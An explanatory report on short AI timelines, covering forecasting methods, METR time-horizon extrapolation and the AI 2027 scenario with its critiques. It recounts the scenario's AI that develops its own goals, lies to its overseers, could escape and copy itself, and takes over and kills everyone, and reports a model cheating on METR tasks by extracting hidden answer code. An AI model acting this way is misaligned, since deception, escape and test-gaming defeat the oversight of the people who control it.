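# Forecasts of Dangerous AI Within Two Years: How They Are Made and How They Have Fared

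## What a two-year forecast claims and how it can be checked

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or cause a stated event. In November 2026, some of the best-known forecasters moved their timelines up to the following year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably exist at some point in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the interviewer as saying that Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees a one in three chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive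 tasks.

These dates are early even among people who fear such outcomes. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that the consensus in that community still puts the extreme risks a few years away, not a few months. A claim of this type combines several predictions under one date, and anyone checking it in December 2027 has to separate them first.

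### The chain of steps

Most takeover forecasts predict the same sequence of steps. AI automates coding at an AI company, and then the research itself. Progress speeds up because the company can run as many AI researchers as its computers can support, and each better system helps build the next. Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement. It leads to superintelligence, and humans lose control.

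The AI Futures Project has names for the steps, which other forecasters also use. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, and superintelligence is far better than those experts. The takeoff is the period from automated coding to superintelligence, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts milestones within it separately. A takeover is a further event, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to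 slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano describes it as AI having overpowered governments and making the decisions that humans used to make.

Each link in the chain needs its own probability and takes time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, a 50% chance of superintelligence by the same deadline if that happens, and a 40% chance of humans losing control by then if both happen. The chance of the whole chain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. A journalist could accurately report this person's forecast as 60% or 12%, depending on which event the report describes. The 50% also depends on when the AI researcher arrives, since a February arrival leaves ten months for the remaining steps and a November arrival leaves one.

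People can accept one link and doubt the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that signs of AI speeding up AI research are evidence about AI research only. Those who expect superintelligence late usually say that a superhuman AI researcher would still lack something from outside its field, such as data from other kinds of work, and measuring research speed at one AI company does not test that claim. The early evidence still counts, but it can raise the forecast only so far. In the invented forecast above, complete certainty about the first link would raise the total only from 12% to 20%.

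"Timeline" can refer to any of these links, or to others. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean by it, including the moment when humans drop out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, the day AIs are visibly in charge, and the death of everyone. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote of a worry that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained in response that some people use such words to mean extinction and others use them for something as mild as a gradual loss of influence.

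In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when an ability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when common products use it, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

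Two other dangers forecast for this period need only part of the chain. One is an epidemic that somebody starts with AI's help. This requires a person who wants to start one and a model good enough at biology to help them even if they lack expert training. The model doesn't need aims of its own or a role in AI research. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in biology or hacking may come before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level), however it is defined.

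The other is mass job loss, which needs capable AI and employers who adopt it. Adoption may well determine when jobs are lost, but it matters little in the takeover chain, where the decisive steps could all happen inside one company. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He gives an even chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and an even chance that it will actually do half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to.

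### Median, mode and "if nobody slows down"

Behind any single year that a forecaster names there is, or should be, a spread of probabilities. Take an invented forecaster who in January 2026 writes down these chances for the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 19% | 27% |
| 2028 | 15% | 42% |
| 2029 | 12% | 54% |
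| 2030 | 9% | 63% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 83% |
| Later or never | 17% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, falls in 2029. The median is later because the distribution is right-skewed, since the milestone can't arrive before the forecast is made but could arrive decades afterwards or never. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 73% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of it. Alexander's real forecast for AI that could do most knowledge work has the same long tail, with 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

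Newspapers have confused these numbers. In *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the year they thought most likely (the mode), and their medians were somewhat later. After the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, the *Guardian* and others compared that mode with the date the new model produces when every setting has its median value. That date is not a mode, and it can differ a good deal from the median of many simulated runs. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the organisation called the comparison wrong but admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, still a large change in nine months.

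A forecast's median date moves later as time passes without the milestone, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. If the invented forecaster reaches the end of 2027 without the milestone, the first two rows drop out and the remaining 73% is rescaled to 100%. Half of 73 is 36.5, and the rows from 2028 onwards add up to that figure early in 2031, so the median has slipped by about a year and a half. A slipping date is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast, as long as it slips no faster than the original numbers imply.

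Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano's one-in-three estimate likewise assumes that nobody slows down. Such forecasts can be tested only if their conditions hold. If the leading companies agree to slow down in spring 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecast remains untested. If they don't slow down and none appears, that is evidence against the forecast, and stronger evidence the more confident the forecaster was.

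An unconditional forecast averages the probabilities with and without a slowdown, weighted by how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Another forecaster who publishes an unconditional 38% may agree with the first on every point.

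The word "substantial" leaves room for dispute. If one company delays one release by two months, a forecaster whose date has passed will be tempted to call that a slowdown, and critics will disagree. Forecasters can address this by stating beforehand which observable act would count as a slowdown, and by publishing an unconditional forecast as well. Publishing a forecast can also affect whether its condition holds. Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for a pause, and if they persuade enough people, the forecast no longer applies. Sarma and colleagues also describe the opposite effect, in which optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up development.

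### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only if anyone can tell from the public record, on a known date, whether the event happened. A question about whether OpenAI will raise a model's risk rating on its own published scale mostly meets this standard, while "Will AI be dangerous by 2028?" does not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people answered questions of the first type. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so the median forecast of a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise can never be scored.

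For questions that do resolve, a standard measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the baseline to improve on. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they really believe.

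On the survey's three surviving risk questions, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Most of the error came from the third question, where the surprise was mostly about how much AI could help non-experts with biology.

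Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster by, let alone one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 10% events happen a tenth of the time, will still sometimes score 0.81. Christiano's forecast is another example. If a year passes with no slowdown and no superintelligence, someone who had said one in three will have given that outcome a 67% chance, and a sceptic who had said 1% will have given it 99%. The outcome favours the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's opinion of either forecaster.

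Forecasts about the far end of the chain have no track record because, as Sarma and colleagues note, no forecast of AGI has been resolved. Skill at forecasting short, well-defined questions may not carry over to an event without precedent. Most of the checking therefore has to happen at the early links, where a forecaster can predict how much coding AI will do by a given month, or how much faster research will go, and others can compare the prediction with what happened.

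### Where the numbers come from

Method can move a date as much as evidence does. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher in the same post, and their central dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. The approaches in use are these:

- Trend extrapolation carries the past growth of some measured quantity forward, such as the length of task AI can complete, and assumes that the trend will not break.
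- Simulation models turn assumptions about computing power, research labour and automation into many possible futures, and modest changes to an uncertain assumption can shift the answer by years.
- Scenario writing works through one future in order, and added detail makes the story more useful but less likely to come true exactly, a trade-off Lifland describes in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).
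- Expert judgement is one informed person's weighing of everything they know, which nobody else can rerun.
- Surveys pool many people's numbers, though wording matters enormously: Sarma and colleagues cite AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.
- Historical comparison starts from earlier technologies, such as electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, and assumes that AI will resemble them.

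Agreement between several methods is weaker evidence when they share an input. The AI Futures Project's new dates relied more on one report than on any other source. In that report, the research nonprofit METR estimated the speed of AI progress at one company, Anthropic. If that estimate is too high, several of the project's methods will be wrong in the same direction.

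## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

To extrapolate, forecasters need a quantity that has grown steadily for years and still has room to grow. Scores on most AI tests are unsuitable because models soon reach the maximum. METR designed its time horizon to avoid this problem. It is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure but reports that the AI Futures Project considers it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

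### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of its tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, describes the rest of the procedure. An AI agent gets six independent tries at every task, a program scores each try, and staff review suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to the agent's results against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

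*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*b*.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses figures from METR's data file for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These correspond to a *b* of roughly 0.6, which gives a shallow curve. On that curve, the model would still succeed about 30% of the time at tasks that take a person 48 hours. Taken literally, the curve also puts the model's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

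A 12-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate is an average, and individual tasks can differ widely from it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. The people in the comparison start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an employee who already knows the code would often be quicker.

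### From seven months to four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that the researchers tested 13 models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a work-month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

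Growth since then has been much faster. Doubling every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025 would have given a little under 4 hours in April 2026. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that month, is about 17 hours. Even the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval, 8.5 hours, is more than twice the extrapolated figure.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which revised the estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. Some of that change came from the tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, and its fit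 for the period since 2023 now gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

These are the last models measured on that set, with 95% intervals in brackets, as Metavert lists them:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
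| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

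### Turning a horizon into a date

The time needed to reach a target horizon is the number of doublings required multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the current one. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. That takes about 24 months at the original paper's seven-month doubling time and 14 months at a four-month doubling time. The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026 and adds two longer targets.

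| Target horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 h) | 3.4 | April 2028 | June 2027 | February 2027 |
| Six work-months | 6.0 | October 2029 | April 2028 | October 2027 |
| One work-year | 7.0 | May 2030 | August 2028 | January 2028 |

Two forecasters with the same data and the same theory of what happens next can predict different dates because they start the trend line in different years. Suppose both agree that a work-year horizon would be enough to automate AI research. The one who extrapolates the trend since 2019 expects that horizon in May 2030, well over two years from December 2026, while the one who extrapolates the trend since 2023 expects it in August 2028, within two years.

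The starting point is uncertain too. The interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, covers 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at the four-month rate. Requiring a higher success rate also moves the forecast later. A forecast of when AI will succeed at work-month tasks 80% of the time has to start from 3.1 hours, which puts the date 23 months away at the faster rate (March 2028) and 40 months away at the slower one (August 2029).

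### Whether the doublings are getting shorter

Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and the horizon can become infinite by a finite date, meaning that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings would then take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 would become infinite in August 2029.

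Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) that the length of tasks AI can do could take less and less time to double. He reasons that an AI general enough to notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working indefinitely, so past some point each doubling should be easier than the last. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doubling time.

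The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. With the numbers above, the superexponential curve reaches a work-month after 12 months and the exponential one after 14, a difference far smaller than METR's error bars. The gap is wider at a work-year, which the curves reach after 21 and 28 months respectively.

In its 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity in finite time. The exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better. Another early test also counted against superexponential growth. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and another commenter pointed out that the superexponential curve published with *AI 2027* reached 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 66 minutes, and Mythos Preview was still below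 4 hours the following April.

Still, growth did speed up around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which companies let models practise on tasks and reward success. Companies could increase this training quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post predicts a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of that power.

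Part of the speed-up may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easy stretch just when the trend seemed to steepen. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. But the easy stretch can't explain the later rise from about an hour in early 2025 to 17 hours in April 2026, which is four doublings in roughly 13 months, because Fithian found a nearly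 straight line on that part of the scale.

METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of the predicted slowdown. If the trend were superexponential, the doubling time should also be shorter than the 89 days that METR estimated in January for models since 2024, but it is not. The simplest reading is that the trend is exponential, became steeper around 2024 and has kept its new slope. However, METR changed the tasks between the two estimates, and a mildly superexponential trend would look much the same so far.

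Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the dispute is partly misconceived because no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Progress that is exponential in human hours could look linear, or faster than exponential, on another equally reasonable measure. This doesn't undermine a forecast as long as some particular horizon reliably marks the point where AI can do the research by itself.

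### Which horizon would be enough

Nobody knows where that point is. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a six-month horizon would let AI companies do their research about twice as fast, and that roughly human-level ability would follow soon after. No measurement exists to support this. A horizon on METR's tasks doesn't translate directly into a horizon on AI research, because horizons vary so much with the type of task.

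Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 represents 17 months of progress, and a factor of 4 represents eight.

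Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write its own tests and then improve its program against them for as long as the budget lasts. A bad decision does little harm, because a failed test exposes it. He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. On each, the AI did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was poor. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised heavily, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, held back mainly by being bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. He didn't name the tasks, so nobody else can repeat the trials.

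Greenblatt believes horizons on these easily checked tasks are already growing superexponentially. He expected them to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026 at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. The surprise helped raise his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He thinks AI has already reached a work-month horizon on some software tasks, but that most AI research either needs expensive experiments to check or depends on judgement, where AI improves more slowly.

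AI's time horizon is shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt put the horizon for randomly chosen internal tasks at a half or a third of METR's figure. Later data suggest a larger gap. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that its agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, while METR's tasks suggest about a week.

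Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the charts badly mislead people about both current ability and future growth. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80%-reliability horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and that extrapolating METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. Naam also finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would reach each horizon about 20 months later than the chart implies (five doublings at four months each). A widening gap means that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly.

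Naam makes a stronger case about the length of tasks AI can do than about how fast that length is growing. The high figures in the comparison are themselves extrapolations, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, when it was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long. At these modest success rates, the horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months, so it at least kept pace with METR's original trend. The slow growth Naam describes is at 80% reliability, which matters more to a company that wants to stop checking the work.

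### Whether METR can still measure the newest models

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, for example, was twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer, so much of the apparent leap may be noise. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter that the staff mean it when they call the measurement extremely noisy.

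Cheating has made time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gives 71, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 18 months of growth at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Using the trend this way is reasonable for assessing one model's risk, but the resulting judgement can't then be used to test whether the trend has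 held.

Longer tasks would not solve every problem, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. They have clear instructions, involve nobody else, and can be scored by a program. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites METR's 16-point scale of messiness, on which the longer tasks in the 2025 study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. When METR had agents' work judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its peers.

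With its November update, METR can again give a rough time horizon for the best models on checkable tasks. It is about a work week, though most of the human times behind it are estimates. For tasks that call for judgement, METR has results but no usable trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was still graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Newer models also struggle with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch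 sets for its employees.

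## The AI 2027 scenario and how it has been graded

The time horizon trend can be used to predict when AI will gain one ability, but not the events leading up to it. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues on 3 April 2025, describes events every few months, and later every month, from mid-2025 until superintelligence. It includes figures for company revenue, research speed and other quantities. Much of the story takes place before 2027, so readers can already compare it with what has happened.

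### The story

The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and a Chinese competitor called DeepCent. It tracks how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's own research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time needed for experiments but excludes growth in computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress.

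| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Personal-assistant agents appear but are unreliable and little used, while coding agents start to work like employees | |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research and therefore also good at hacking | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates much routine coding | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalize its AI research and concentrates its chips at one huge site | |
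| Late 2026 | A cheap version of Agent-1 upsets the job market for junior programmers | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which never stops training, might be able to escape and copy itself if it wanted to | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a superhuman coder | 4 |

The remaining steps to superintelligence take nine months. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the superhuman AI researcher has a multiplier of 25, and the superintelligence at the end of the year has a multiplier of 2,000. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's AI develops its own goals and starts plotting against the people who run it. Researchers discover that it has been lying about work that could expose it, the news leaks, and OpenBrain has to decide whether to go back to a weaker model.

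The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the government, which fears China, spreads the AI through the military and the civil service. Once the AI has had enough robots built to do without people, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers join the project and switch to a design whose reasoning people can read. The project then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials, who use their power fairly well.

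Kokotajlo and colleagues trusted the first half of the AI 2027 scenario much more than the second. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. After that, the scenario has AI speeding up research, which makes progress faster than those trends, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

### How the authors wrote it and what they claimed

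The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play companies and governments, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

The date came from lead author Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. In the discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one of the authors explained that it was too late by then to set the whole story a year later. The authors therefore noted in the first footnote that the date was closer to their mode than to their medians.

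Few readers remember a footnote when a scenario has a year in its title and months as chapter headings, as AI 2027 does. *Comments on AI 2027* called the title very odd because the accompanying forecasts gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. It warned that, by the scenario authors' own beliefs, the prediction would probably fail just before anyone needed it. The scenario's authors replied that every forecaster's most likely year was still roughly 2027, and in November 2025 they added a note about this to the top of the page.

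Writing a story one likely step at a time also tends to make it too fast, as a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) pointed out, because a step can run much further behind schedule than ahead of it. If a story has ten steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of taking two months, a 30% chance of taking four and a 20% chance of taking eight, a writer who picks the most likely duration for each step gets a total of 20 months. The average total is 38 months, and the chance that all ten steps take two months is about one in a thousand. Lifland answered that the authors had not worked quite so mechanically and had also tried to make the scenario plausible as a whole.

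### The forecast published alongside it

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate supplement, contains the statistical case for 2027. It estimates when a company will first have a superhuman coder. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

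One of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 work-months, about 10 doublings away, while Lifland thought it would need 10 work-years, about 16 doublings away. Both gave a 40% to 45% chance to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave the same or a slightly higher chance to a plain exponential, and 10% to a slowing trend. If the doubling time stays constant, AI reaches Jurkovic's horizon in December 2028 and Lifland's in April 2031. On the superexponential curve, the dates are August 2027 and April 2028. The method then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release,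 and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research.

The other method, benchmarks and gaps, begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, and then how long AI would need to acquire the other skills the job requires, such as handling huge codebases or working from vague instructions without automatic tests. They measured these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Jurkovic's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 33 months, and Lifland's to about 43. Most of these estimates are educated guesses.

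For both methods a program drew a value for every uncertain quantity, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times. The forecasters then adjusted the results for anything the models left out, such as geopolitics. These were the median years for a superhuman coder:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | not used |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
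| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last column comes from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, which joined the project and disagreed with its conclusion. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses the benchmarks-and-gaps method but forecasts January 2032, because FutureSearch's gaps add up to about 75 months. The largest disagreement was over the gap for working without ready-made feedback, which FutureSearch put at 18 months, Lifland at 6 and Jurkovic at 3. METR still has no usable trend for this type of work. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch says it had also expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to cause delays.

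### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model and its code in detail, focusing on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve makes the horizon infinite after 45 months, around December 2028, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user had tried starting the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which moved the median date to 2035 but left the most likely date at mid-2026.

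titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it could reproduce the past. The superexponential curve, once combined with the assumed speed-up from AI, missed METR's earlier measurements. The speed-up formula gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were then making research slower than having none. Other complaints concerned the presentation. The authors had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had typed in themselves. A widely shared graph of the "AI 2027" time horizon trend didn't come from the model at all. And titotal drew six curves that could all be defended with the same data, with arrival dates ranging from within a year to never.

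Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Their full answer, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), attributes the impossible multiplier to a bug. The multiplier was supposed to rise as AI improved, from 1.1 to 8.5, Lifland's estimate for a superhuman coder. It should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing this alone delayed the median by about nine months. With other corrections, many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

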